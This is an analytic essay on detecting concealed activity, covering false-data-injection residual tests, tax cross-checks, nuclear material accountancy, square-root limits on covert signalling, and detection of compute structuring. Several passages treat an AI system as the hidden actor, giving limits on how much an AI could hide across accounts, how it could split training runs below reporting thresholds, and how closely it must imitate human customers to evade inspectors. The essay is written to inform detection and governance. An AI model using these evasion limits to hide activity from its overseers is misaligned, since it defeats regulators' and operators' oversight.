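Whether the alarm sounds depends on how large $c$ is compared with the noise. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) gives the general formula for the detection probability, the upper tail of a non-central chi-squared distribution. For the shop it gives these values, with a false-alarm probability of 5%:

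| Activity hidden (thousands of dollars) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability from one month's readings | 10% | 29% | 58% | 84% | 99.5% |

So the sealed meter makes it very hard to hide 30 in one month, but it hardly affects a shopkeeper who hides 5.

The alarm also doesn't show which readings are false. In the third row the largest residual, 19, belongs to electricity, the only reading that wasn't falsified. Grid engineers traditionally dealt with faulty meters by discarding the reading with the largest residual and fitting the rest again. That works when one meter fails by chance, but here it would discard the sealed electricity meter's reading and leave 73 and 68, which agree well and give an estimate of 70.5. The inspector therefore has to decide which reading to trust before looking at the residuals.

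To rule out invisible changes altogether, it is "necessary and sufficient" to protect a set of basic measurements, as Bobba and colleagues showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010). This is a smallest set of readings from which one can work out every unknown. Its size equals the number of unknowns, as Bi and Zhang point out in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013). This protection is sufficient because an invisible change must leave every protected reading as it was, and if those readings determine all the unknowns, none of the unknowns can have changed.

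The shop has one unknown, so one protected measurement is enough. With more unknowns, it also matters which measurements the inspector protects. A firm might repair phones and sell software, which the law taxes at different rates. If a bank and a payment company each report the firm's total income, there are two protected measurements for two unknowns, but the firm can still pass off repair income as software income without changing either total. The trick would fail if the second record instead came from a supplier of spare parts and showed how many repairs the firm did. Bi and Zhang's more general theorem covers partial protection. It states that an unknown is safe if and only if the protected measurements alone determine it. An inspector who cared only about the firm's total income would need only the bank's record.

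Adding readings that the hidden actor controls doesn't increase this protection, no matter how many are added, but a single reading the actor has overlooked can be enough. Suppose the shopkeeper lowers all three readings by 30, which would go undetected in a test of those three alone, but doesn't know that the inspector also has a wholesaler's delivery records, which measure activity just as well. With four readings, the false changes add $3c^2/4$, or 675, to the sum of squares, compared with a limit of about 195.

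All of this assumes that the hidden actor cannot alter some of the readings. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) call absolute protection "a very strong assumption" and treat each meter's security as dependent on how much the defender spends on it. Real meters and ledgers differ a lot in how secure they are, so "protected" is better read as "hard to alter".

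### Readings that agree too well

A shopkeeper who subtracts 30 from real readings keeps their random errors, but one who invents the readings has to invent the errors too. If the invented readings are 70.1, 69.9 and 70.0, their squared residuals add up to 0.02. Real readings with a standard deviation of 5 would give a sum that small only about once in 2,500 months. A test that sets only an upper limit on the sum will never flag the invented readings.

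Liu, Wu and Liu found this flaw in forgeries made by neural networks (*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, 2026). They trained three kinds of network on past readings from simulated power grids and had them generate false ones. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the likely values for its input. It therefore reproduces the regular part of the data and leaves out much of the random error, which it can't predict. The typical sum of squared residuals was 4 to 44 times smaller for the forgeries than for real readings.

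The usual test, which has only an upper limit, detected at most 5% of the forgeries, about the same rate at which it flags real data. Adding a lower limit raised detection to between 89% and 99%, with false alarms at about 4%. Three standard anomaly detectors applied to the residuals did no better than the usual test, because they are designed to find data far from the normal range, and these forgeries were closer to its centre than real data are.

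The result depends on knowing what ordinary noise looks like. When the simulated errors were correlated or followed a different distribution, the test with two limits detected 70% to 88% of forgeries. The experiments also left out the hidden actors who matter most here, those who adapt to the lower limit. Anyone who has read the paper knows that real readings scatter, but matching the amount of scatter and its pattern across many readings takes more knowledge than getting the averages right. Adding a lower limit also takes the inspector almost no effort.

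### Sales that could be checked and costs that could not

Tax authorities run this kind of cross-check on firms. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador first did so on a large scale. The tax authority estimated firms' revenue from customers' purchase records, card sales, customs data and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010 that declared less revenue than it had estimated. The notices about 2008 mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, while those about 2009 and 2010 included the authority's estimate.

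Between 11% and 19% of firms filed an amended return, depending on the round. Among those that raised their declared revenue, firms that knew the authority's figure added 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy, compared with 36 cents for firms that didn't know it. More than a third of the amended returns for 2009 and 2010 matched the figure exactly.

But the firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Their taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy. The entry they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

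Carrillo and colleagues calculate that tax collection would have risen by $193 million if every firm notified about 2009 and 2010 had declared the authority's figure and changed nothing else. Firms that did file new returns would have accounted for about $23 million of that. The notices actually brought in about $2 million. Most of the potential revenue was lost because firms ignored the notice, and the costs that other firms added to their new returns offset most of the rest.

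The protection rule explains the second loss. Taxable profit depends on revenue and costs, and the tax authority had a protected measurement only of revenue. Once a firm had raised its reported revenue to the authority's figure, the revenue residual was zero. The firm could then report higher costs to bring its taxable profit back to the old level, and the authority had nothing to compare those costs with. Suppliers' records showed some of the firm's purchases, but they set only a minimum for its costs, because a firm can always claim to have bought something from a seller who doesn't report.

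Some of the added costs may have been real. Of all returns, 26% declared lower costs than other parties' records showed. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that firms did this because the authority chose audits partly by profit rate, so a firm that hid revenue and costs together could look small without looking suspicious. But if firms had just forgotten part of their business, that part should have been about as profitable as the rest, and they found no correlation between the two profit rates. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue. They conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake, but could not say how much.

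Enforcement was also unusually weak. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if the notice had been delivered by hand, but the authority sent notices by email to save money. Better enforcement would presumably have brought more replies, but an inspector would still have had to audit each firm's costs in person.

### Changing the activity instead of the reading

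The notices concerned years that were already over, so the firms could change only what they reported. In later years they could also change what they did, for example by selling more to customers who don't report their purchases. Carrillo and colleagues expect such responses but did not measure them.

Protecting a measurement doesn't prevent this. When the baker switched to a gas oven, the electricity meter stayed accurate but $H$ changed, because a unit of baking no longer added a unit to the electricity reading. If the shopkeeper found a way to use 30 units less electricity for the same activity, and lowered the cash and tax figures by 30, all three readings would agree on a false figure of 70, even with the meter sealed. Bobba and colleagues' guarantee holds only while $H$ stays fixed.

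Changing an activity usually costs more than falsifying a number. The baker has to buy a gas oven and pay for the gas, and the gas company then has a record of him. If nothing can replace the input that the inspector measures, the only honest way to lower the reading is to do less of the activity, which is the purpose of a legal limit.

### When the hidden actor's model is slightly wrong

Both methods require good knowledge of $H$. Suppose the electricity reading falls by only 0.8 units for each unit that activity falls, because the fridges run however few customers come in. The shopkeeper can alter all three readings but assumes that each falls by a full unit, and so lowers them all from 100 to 70. If activity were really 70, the electricity reading would be 76, and this gap of 6 leaves a residual.

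In general, a hidden actor who believes the table is $\tilde{H}$ will make the change

$$\tilde{H}c = Hc + (\tilde{H}-H)c$$

The first part is invisible, but the second usually leaves a residual that grows in proportion to the amount hidden. If the shopkeeper uses the wrong model, the chance of detection is 14% when hiding 30 and 45% when hiding 60. A small mistake therefore limits how much the shopkeeper can safely hide, but it doesn't expose every attempt.

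Grid operators can cause such mistakes deliberately by altering the electrical properties of their lines, so that a hidden actor's knowledge goes out of date. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) found that random alterations don't guarantee detection. Small alterations can leave many of the false changes designed for the old grid undetected, while large ones expose most of them but make the grid more expensive to run. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proves that if the defender keeps changing the system in suitable ways, a hidden actor can't make the error in the estimate grow indefinitely without making the residual grow indefinitely too.

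An inspector of businesses has a harder job than a grid operator, whose $H$ follows from physical laws and known equipment. Nobody knows the shop's 0.8 that precisely, or the corresponding figure for a whole country in a slump. If electricity use falls one for one with activity in some honest shops, one of those shops with an activity of 70 would produce exactly the readings the shopkeeper faked. The inspector can exploit the shopkeeper's mistake only by knowing this shop's electricity use better than the shopkeeper does.

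## How much can be hidden by spreading it thinly?

An inspector with a sealed electricity meter who tests one month at a time has only a 10% chance of noticing that a shopkeeper hides $5,000 a month. But the inspector can keep the old readings and test them together. Each month, the inspector records how far the electricity reading lies above the average of the cash and tax readings. If the shopkeeper hides nothing, this gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $6,100. After 24 months of hiding, the gaps add up to about $120,000, while the total random error has a standard deviation of only $30,000 because the monthly errors partly cancel. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, the detection probability is now 99%.

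The natural response to a hidden actor who spreads activity thinly is *pooling*, which means adding up many observations and testing the total instead of testing each one alone. Much of the theory comes from nuclear inspection, where statisticians assumed that the person they were trying to catch knew the test.

### Material unaccounted for

Someone who wants plutonium for a bomb might take it from a civilian plant a little at a time. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's books with its stocks, a method called material accountancy. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, describe how it works. The inspector takes the stock at the start of a period, $I_0$, adds the net flow into the plant, $D$, and subtracts the stock at the end, $I_1$. The result is the material unaccounted for:

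$$\text{MUF} = I_0 + D - I_1$$

A plant that starts with 500 kg of material, receives a net 20 kg and ends with 517 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. Matter doesn't vanish, so if none was diverted, the true amount unaccounted for is zero. Measurement errors scatter the measured amount around zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$.

The inspector raises the alarm if the figure exceeds a limit. If the false-alarm probability is $\alpha$ and someone has taken an amount $\mu$, the detection probability is

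$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma} - U(1-\alpha)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $U$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so $U(1-\alpha)$ is the inspector's limit in standard deviations. The same formula applies to the bakery test, where the limit was 2 standard deviations and the larger undeclared batch was 3, which gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

Over several periods, the hidden actor can take everything at once or a little each time, and the inspector doesn't know which. Avenhaus and Zamir treat this as a game. The hidden actor wants a total of $M$ and divides it between the periods so as to make detection as unlikely as possible. The inspector picks the test that makes detection as likely as possible, with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ for the whole series. Their Theorem 2.6 gives the detection probability when both choose well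 and the errors follow a normal distribution:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma\mathbf{1}}} - U(1-\alpha)\right)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each period's error on the diagonal and the covariances between periods everywhere else. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so $\mathbf{1}'\Sigma\mathbf{1}$ adds up every entry in the table, which gives the variance of the sum of all the readings. This is therefore the one-period formula applied to that sum, and the best test uses only the sum.

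The sum wins for a reason that matters whenever the hidden actor has read the textbook. Its detection probability depends on $M$ alone, so no way of dividing $M$ between the periods lowers it. The hidden actor, for their part, can choose the division

$$m = \frac{M}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma\mathbf{1}}\,\Sigma\mathbf{1}$$

Against a known division $m$, the most powerful test weights the readings by $\Sigma^{-1}m$. For this division the weights are all equal, so even an inspector who had seen the plan could do no better than add up the readings. If the errors are independent, the amount hidden in each account is proportional to the variance of its error. If one account's error has a standard deviation of 10 and another's has 20, the second account should hold four times as much.

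The result holds when the hidden actor fixes the plan in advance, the speed of detection doesn't matter, and the inspector knows $\Sigma$. Avenhaus and Zamir also analysed a two-period game in which the hidden actor can give up after a bad first reading and early detection has value. They solved it numerically because its equations were too complex to solve exactly.

### One account at a time, or all together

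The formula for periods also applies to accounts. Suppose an AI system keeps 100 accounts and hides 3 units of income in each. Ordinary variation in each account has a standard deviation of 10 units and is independent across accounts.

Suppose 3 units are hidden in each of 100 accounts, the noise in each account has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the inspector accepts an overall false-alarm probability of 5%. If the inspector tests the accounts one by one, the limit for each has to be about 33 units. An honest account exceeds that limit 0.05% of the time and an account with 3 units hidden in it 0.14% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 100 accounts raises the alarm is 13%. If the inspector adds the accounts up first, the hidden total is 300 units against noise of $10\sqrt{100} = 100$, and the detection probability is 91%.

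| Accounts, with 3 hidden in each | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, tested singly | 9% | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Detection probability, pooled | 9% | 24% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, proved that for a fixed total of material missing from a nuclear plant, one inventory at the end of the year always gives a higher detection probability than several inventories that the inspector tests separately, without using the earlier results. Under some further assumptions about the measurement errors, the detection probability falls towards the false-alarm probability as the number of separate tests grows, so an inspector who tests often enough does little better than one who accuses plants at random.

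Pooling delays detection, since an inspector who waits for the annual total can't raise the alarm earlier in the year. In a calculation with realistic plant data, Avenhaus and Frick found that an intermediate number of inventories gave the shortest expected time to detection. They suggest setting a minimum detection probability and then taking as many inventories as it allows. An inspector of AI systems may have to accept a weaker test that gives results sooner, because a program might have emptied its accounts by the end of the year, whereas a plant will still be there.

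Someone can still hide a limited amount when the detector pools accounts. If the hidden actor accepts a 50% chance of detection and the false-alarm probability is 5%, the most they can hide in $n$ accounts is $1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 10$ units, that is about 165 units in 100 accounts, 1,645 in 10,000 and 16,450 in a million. The total grows with the number of accounts, but the amount per account shrinks from 1.6 units to 0.16 to 0.016. If each account also has 100 units of declared income, the hidden share falls from 1.6% to less than 0.02%.

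### The square-root law

The same $\sqrt{n}$ appears in radio communication, as a limit on how much a sender can transmit without a listener knowing that anyone is sending. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved that in $n$ uses of a channel with normally distributed noise, a sender can get a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ to the receiver while the listener does hardly better than guessing. If the sender tries to send more, for large $n$ either the listener detects the message almost surely or the receiver can't read it. The listener can detect the message by measuring the signal's average power, without knowing anything about the code.

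This result favors the sender by assuming that she shares a secret with the receiver in advance and knows that the noise at the listener's end is at least a certain level. If she doesn't know that minimum level, she has to send less.

Bash and colleagues trace the law to a general property of statistical tests. Relative entropy measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. If a hidden actor shifts the distribution of one reading by a small amount $\delta$, the relative entropy is about

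$$\tfrac{1}{2} J \delta^2$$

where $J$ depends on the noise (for an account with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $1/\sigma^2$). Over $n$ independent readings it adds up to $\tfrac{1}{2} n J \delta^2$. To keep this total fixed, the hidden actor has to shrink $\delta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the hidden total, $n\delta$, grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The square makes small changes very hard to see one at a time, but the number of readings eventually overcomes it. The same reasoning applies to steganography, the hiding of messages in images and other files, where a sender can safely alter about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ symbols.

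*Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) shows a sharp threshold for how quickly a signal must weaken to stay hidden. When the strength of the signal relative to the noise falls as $n^{-\tau}$, the listener's advantage over guessing shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows if $\tau$ is above one half, but detection approaches certainty if $\tau$ is below one half. A hidden actor who grows slightly too fast is therefore hard to detect at first but is eventually exposed.

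A measurer can also lower the noise by predicting more of it. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives the listener everything he could physically learn about the other signals on the channel, and lets him subtract his best estimate of them before he tests. The hidden message still grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but the multiplier is proportional to the variance of what remains after the subtraction. An inspector who can account for weather, seasons and holidays in an electricity reading gets a similar benefit. For the accounts, where the limit depends on the standard deviation, halving $\sigma$ halves the amount that someone can hide, which helps the inspector as much as having four times as many accounts.

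### When more data do not help

All of this assumes that errors in different accounts are independent. A cold winter, a change in prices or a fault in one make of meter affects many accounts at once. Suppose each account has its own error, with a standard deviation of 10, plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is the same in every account. The variance of the sum is then

$$n \times 10^2 + n^2 \times 0.5^2$$

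The shared error is trivial in a single account, but at 400 accounts it contributes as much to the variance of the sum as all the separate errors combined. At 10,000 accounts, it raises the noise of the sum from 1,000 to about 5,100. The table shows how much a hidden actor can keep in each account with a 50% chance of being detected.

| Accounts | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden per account, independent errors only | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
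| Hidden per account, with the shared error | 1.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

After a few thousand accounts, more data hardly help, and the hidden total grows in proportion to $n$ again. Theorem 2.6 remains correct, since the covariances in $\Sigma$ include the shared error, but the detection probability it gives is low. The cold winters caused a shared error in national shadow-economy estimates, and adding more households would not have averaged it out.

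An inspector can remove a shared error, such as the effect of the winter, by comparing the suspect accounts with accounts known to be honest, because the error affects both. Without such accounts, the inspector cannot distinguish 0.5 hidden in every account from a shared error of 0.5.

Nuclear inspectors can derive their baseline from the conservation of matter, but no similar law determines what an honest company earns. An inspector therefore has to estimate the baseline from data, and the estimate will include any hiding that began before the data did. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe how geneticists estimate a baseline when comparing thousands of genes in two groups of patients. The test statistics often don't follow the distribution that theory predicts for unaffected genes, so researchers subtract the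 average over all genes and rescale by the observed spread. That works because only a few genes differ between the groups. An inspector who did the same with the 100 accounts would subtract the 3 hidden units from each account, and the sum would be zero however much the AI system had hidden.

Uncertainty about the size of the noise can do similar damage. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that a receiver that knows the noise power only to within a range can't reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long it listens. Radio engineers call this limit the SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. In the simulations in *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008), the detection probability of a simple power detector rose with the number of samples when the noise was known, but hardly changed when it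 was uncertain. With uncertain noise, the detector also raised far more false alarms than its designers had allowed for.

This breaks the square-root law, because a sender who stays below the wall can transmit indefinitely. But *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the usual analysis exaggerates how much a sender gains. Suppose the noise power could be up to about 10% above or below its usual value. If it is at the bottom of that range, a sender can add up to 19% of the usual noise power, and the total will still be within the range that noise alone could produce. Earlier work treated this as the amount a sender could hide. However, the sender can't count on the noise being at the bottom, and when it is near the top, even a weak signal pushes the total out of the range. He, Yan and colleagues therefore average over the possible noise levels.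 If the sender wants the listener's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection to add up to at least 90%, their formula allows a signal of only about 1.8% of the usual noise power. The allowed signal falls to zero as the sender's tolerance for risk does.

Accomplices can deliberately create uncertainty. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the field, reports that a sender can hide an amount proportional to $n$ if a friendly transmitter adds noise of varying power. The power has to vary when the listener has unlimited time, because he would eventually learn a constant level and allow for it. The economic equivalent would be a partner whose legitimate business varies unpredictably and runs through the same accounts.

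ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, list other exceptions, including a sender who knows the current state of the channel and a second user who cooperates. They also study a case in which the sender needs no such help. Suppose a meter records only "high" or "low", and honest activity produces "high" on half of all days. One undeclared activity produces "high" on 30% of days and another on 70%. If a hidden actor picks between the two at random each day, with equal probability, the meter reads "high" on half of all days, and an inspector cannot distinguish that record from an honest one, however much data they collect. ZivariFard and colleagues show that a hidden actor can find such mixtures more easily when there are more kinds of activity than possible readings. An inspector should therefore prefer a record with many possible values, such as hourly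 electricity use, to one that sorts businesses into a few classes.

### Not knowing which accounts to add

The pooled test detected the 100 accounts with a probability of 91% because the inspector knew which 100 to add up. If they are scattered among 9,900 honest accounts and the inspector has to add up all 10,000, the hidden total is still 300, but the noise of the sum rises to 1,000 and the detection probability drops to 9%. Adding up only the 100 most suspicious accounts doesn't solve the problem, because the 100 highest readings among 10,000 honest accounts would exceed their baselines by about 2,700 in total by chance alone, nine times as much as the AI system hid.

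Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, ask when anyone can detect activity that is both rare and weak. Out of $n$ accounts, a fraction $n^{-\beta}$ hide something, and each of those hides $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ standard deviations. A larger $\beta$ means fewer guilty accounts, and a larger $r$ means that each hides more. They consider $\beta$ between one half and one, where the guilty accounts number fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ and barely affect the overall sum. They also keep $r$ below one, so that the amount in a guilty account is smaller than the largest random error among the honest ones. Detection is possible if $r$ exceeds

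$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Above this boundary, the best test makes almost no errors once $n$ is large enough, but below it no test does much better than guessing. The formula gives these values for a million accounts, though they are a rough guide because the theory is exact only as $n$ goes to infinity.

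| Guilty accounts out of a million | 251 | 32 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary per account, in standard deviations | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Boundary in total, in standard deviations | 417 | 83 | 14 |

By comparison, an actor who could spread activity thinly across all one million accounts could hide a total of about 1,645 standard deviations at a 50% chance of detection. Concentrating the activity in a few accounts therefore lowers the total an actor can hide, as Theorem 2.6 implies. Rare activity matters because most hidden actors control only a few accounts and cannot spread their activity more widely.

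The likelihood ratio test, the most powerful test, reaches the boundary only if the inspector knows how many accounts are guilty and how much each hides. Donoho and Jin proved that a method called higher criticism reaches it without that knowledge. John Tukey had suggested the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 results significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance at every significance level, and takes the level at which the excess is largest relative to its ordinary variation.

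In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin simulated a million readings, with 0.1% shifted upwards by 2 standard deviations, and the method clearly separated these data from pure noise. If each reading comes from one account, about 233 honest accounts will exceed their baseline by more than 3.5 standard deviations by chance, give or take 15. The thousand guilty accounts add about 67 more, which is over four times that variation, so their presence is detectable. The evidence is strongest well above the amount that each account hides, because honest readings become rare faster than guilty ones as the threshold rises. But the inspector still doesn't know who is guilty, since more than three quarters of the 300 accounts above 3.5 standard deviations are honest.

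Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the boundary to data that don't follow a normal distribution, and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. However, the inspector has to know the distribution of honest readings far into its tail, where economic data are hardest to model. If the true chance of an honest reading above 3.5 standard deviations were 0.030% instead of 0.023%, honest accounts alone would produce the whole excess. Donoho and Jin's leukaemia data show how much the assumed distribution can matter. The probability of getting so strong a result by chance was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal distributions, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by repeatedly shuffling the data.

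### Splitting a computing job

Laws that require AI developers to report large training runs give them a reason to split one run into several smaller ones. Splitting activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold is called *structuring*, a term borrowed from the practice of breaking up bank transactions to avoid money-laundering checks. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies, which rent out computing, to detect structuring by adding the parts back together.

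Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model. It also assumes that these companies record how much computing each job uses, how long it takes and how much data it sends, that they know who their customers are, and that they share information about large jobs with one another or a regulator. Finally, it assumes that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months. Cloud companies already collect most of these records, but only some of the sharing was in place when Seferis and Fist wrote. They expect the main obstacles to be political.

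Their first algorithm marks a job as possible training if its total operations, operations per second or bandwidth between machines exceeds the limit set for that measure. They suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ total operations per job when the reporting threshold is $10^{26}$, the figure in a 2023 American executive order that the government has since revoked. The lower limit is meant to catch pieces as small as one hundredth the size of a reportable run.

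The second algorithm pools all of a customer's marked jobs. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, along with jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be enough to train a leading model within three or four years, an inspector takes a closer look. A hundred consecutive jobs of $10^{24}$ operations would add up to $10^{26}$ and trigger an inspection, though no single job came near the threshold.

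Statistical noise is a much smaller problem here than with income or electricity bills, because the cloud company can count operations fairly exactly. The difficulty is knowing which jobs belong together. The algorithm adds up each customer's jobs, so it works only if identity checks reveal when several accounts have the same owner. It can also combine unrelated jobs. A laboratory that ran a hundred unrelated experiments of $10^{24}$ operations would reach the same total as one that split a single run into a hundred jobs of that size. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because, they argue, few customers are large enough to cause them. They did not test the method on data, so there is no estimate of its false-alarm or detection probability.

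Their best argument is that disguising a training job can't reduce the operations, speed and bandwidth that the training itself needs. A developer can make training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a service that answers users, by adding fake traffic or unnecessary calculations. But these only add to the job, so one that would have exceeded the limits still does. The argument depends on the cloud company taking protected measurements, and it doesn't cover a developer with its own chips.

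Better training methods do reduce the computing a job needs. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train in 2023 would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026, and a regulator who left the threshold unchanged would miss it even if the developer did no structuring. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the thresholds regularly.

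The method fails when the parts of a training run hardly need to communicate. Normally they exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. If a model occupies 200 gigabytes and training takes 100,000 steps, each part would send about 20 million gigabytes. Researchers have trained small models, of 100 million to a billion parameters, with about 500 times less communication. The same reduction here would still leave 40,000 gigabytes. Seferis and Fist think an inspector would notice that much data being sent at regular intervals by jobs that would normally exchange nothing with the outside world. But developers might train separate parts of a model independently and combine them only at the end, which would leave almost no traffic to find. The experiments Seferis and Fist cite date from 2023 and 2024, and those with reduced communication used only 32 chips in four servers, so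 the results are weak evidence about what is possible in late 2026. If such training worked at full scale, Seferis and Fist say, regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed.

This failure case is the normal one for hidden economic activity, as opposed to training. A thousand copies of an AI system that serve different customers have no updates to exchange, so a rule that adds up parallel jobs only when they share data would treat them as a thousand small, unrelated businesses. To enforce a limit on the computing that one AI system controls, an inspector would have to add up all jobs run for the same owner, whether or not they communicate, and would need reliable records of who each job runs for.

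## Can an AI pass for ordinary human customers and traders?

An inspector who can't find out who owns an account may still be able to tell from its behaviour that no person is running it. People buy lunch at lunchtime, trade in round numbers and forget their passwords. To pass off a thousand accounts as a thousand ordinary customers, an AI system has to reproduce such habits, and a standard result in statistics shows how accurately it must do so.

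### How close is close enough

A shop might record whether each purchase takes place at night. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of each outcome when people do the shopping and $p(x)$ the probability when the AI does. The relative entropy, or divergence, again measures how easily an observer can tell the two apart:

$$D = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For an inspector with $n$ independent purchases to examine, every possible test obeys

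$$\text{false-alarm probability} + \text{probability of missing the AI} \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}$$

An inspector who accuses 5% of accounts at random wrongly accuses 5% of ordinary accounts and misses the AI 95% of the time, so the two error rates add up to 1. The square root is the most that any test can reduce that sum.

To guarantee that this gain stays within 0.1 over 10,000 purchases, the AI must keep its divergence to about two millionths or less. An inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm probability would then detect it at most 15% of the time. A slightly worse imitation might also escape, but the limit can't be much looser. For example, if the AI's only mistake is to spend slightly too much on average, and the amounts follow a normal distribution, the exact limit is about three millionths.

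If people make 20% of their purchases at night, an AI limited to a divergence of two millionths can make between 19.92% and 20.08% of its purchases at night. If it makes 21% at night, the divergence is about 0.0003, and an inspector who counts the night purchases among 10,000 has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the AI. With only 100 purchases the chance is about 8%, so the inspector has to pool purchases, as with small amounts hidden in many accounts.

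The AI also has to estimate the 20% night share from a sample of human purchases. If it estimates $k$ separate probabilities from $N$ purchases, sampling error leaves an average divergence of about $k/(2N)$. Reducing that to two millionths for the night share alone requires about 250,000 purchases.

### Matching the parts and missing the whole

Real records contain many facts about each purchase, and those facts depend on one another. Suppose half of all human purchases happen at weekends, half cost more than $50, and people tend to make their large purchases at weekends. Then 30% of purchases might be large weekend ones, 30% small weekday ones, and 20% each of the other two kinds. An AI that matches both overall proportions but chooses the day and the amount separately will make 25% of each kind.

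A test of either fact alone will never reveal this AI. But the divergence for the two facts together is 0.02, ten thousand times the limit. Large weekend purchases and small weekday ones together make up 60% of people's purchases, but only about 50% of the AI's. By counting them in a sample of 200 purchases, an inspector can detect the AI with a probability of 89%, at a false-alarm probability of 5%.

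The number of combinations grows quickly. The table shows what an AI would have to learn if the shop recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about each purchase.

| What the AI matches | Probabilities to learn | Human purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact on its own | 20 | 5 million |
| Each fact and each pair | 210 | 53 million |
| Every combination of facts | 1,048,575 | 260 billion |

The last row exaggerates the difficulty, because human habits have regularities that a good model can learn from far fewer examples. The inspector also has to learn how people behave before noticing that an AI behaves differently. A bank or a large shop probably has the advantage in this, since it holds millions of private customer records, while an AI system has learned mostly from public text.

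A hidden actor could copy one real customer's history exactly instead of learning which facts occur together in real histories, but two customers would then have the same history. Colombian officials left this kind of duplication when they reused one set of answers for 45,000 people.

### What digits reveal

Digit tests are a popular way to look for invented numbers. They rest on Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many sets of numbers that range from small to very large. The probability that a number starts with the digit $N$ is

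$$P(N) = \log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

So 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. For example, a bank balance that grows by 5% a year takes 47.2 years to get from $1,000 to $10,000. It spends 14.2 of those years, or 30.1%, between $1,000 and $2,000, and only 2.2 years between $9,000 and $10,000.

Auditors look for accounts that deviate from Benford's law, on the theory that people who make up numbers use the first digits too evenly. Andreas Diekmann (2007), in *Not the First Digit!*, tested this with regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity varies with another. Low first digits were more common than high ones both in published coefficients and in those he asked participants to invent. The later digits of the invented numbers fitted the law less well, so he recommended that fraud checks concentrate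 on the later digits.

When Diekmann's participants made up numbers, they instinctively chose first digits that roughly followed Benford's law. A program can get every digit right by drawing its numbers from the law's formula. A digit test is therefore useful against an AI that has read about the law only if the AI hasn't tried to pass it. But an invented invoice total also has to equal price times quantity, and a supplier may hold a copy of the invoice to check it against.

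### A crowd of traders that wasn't there

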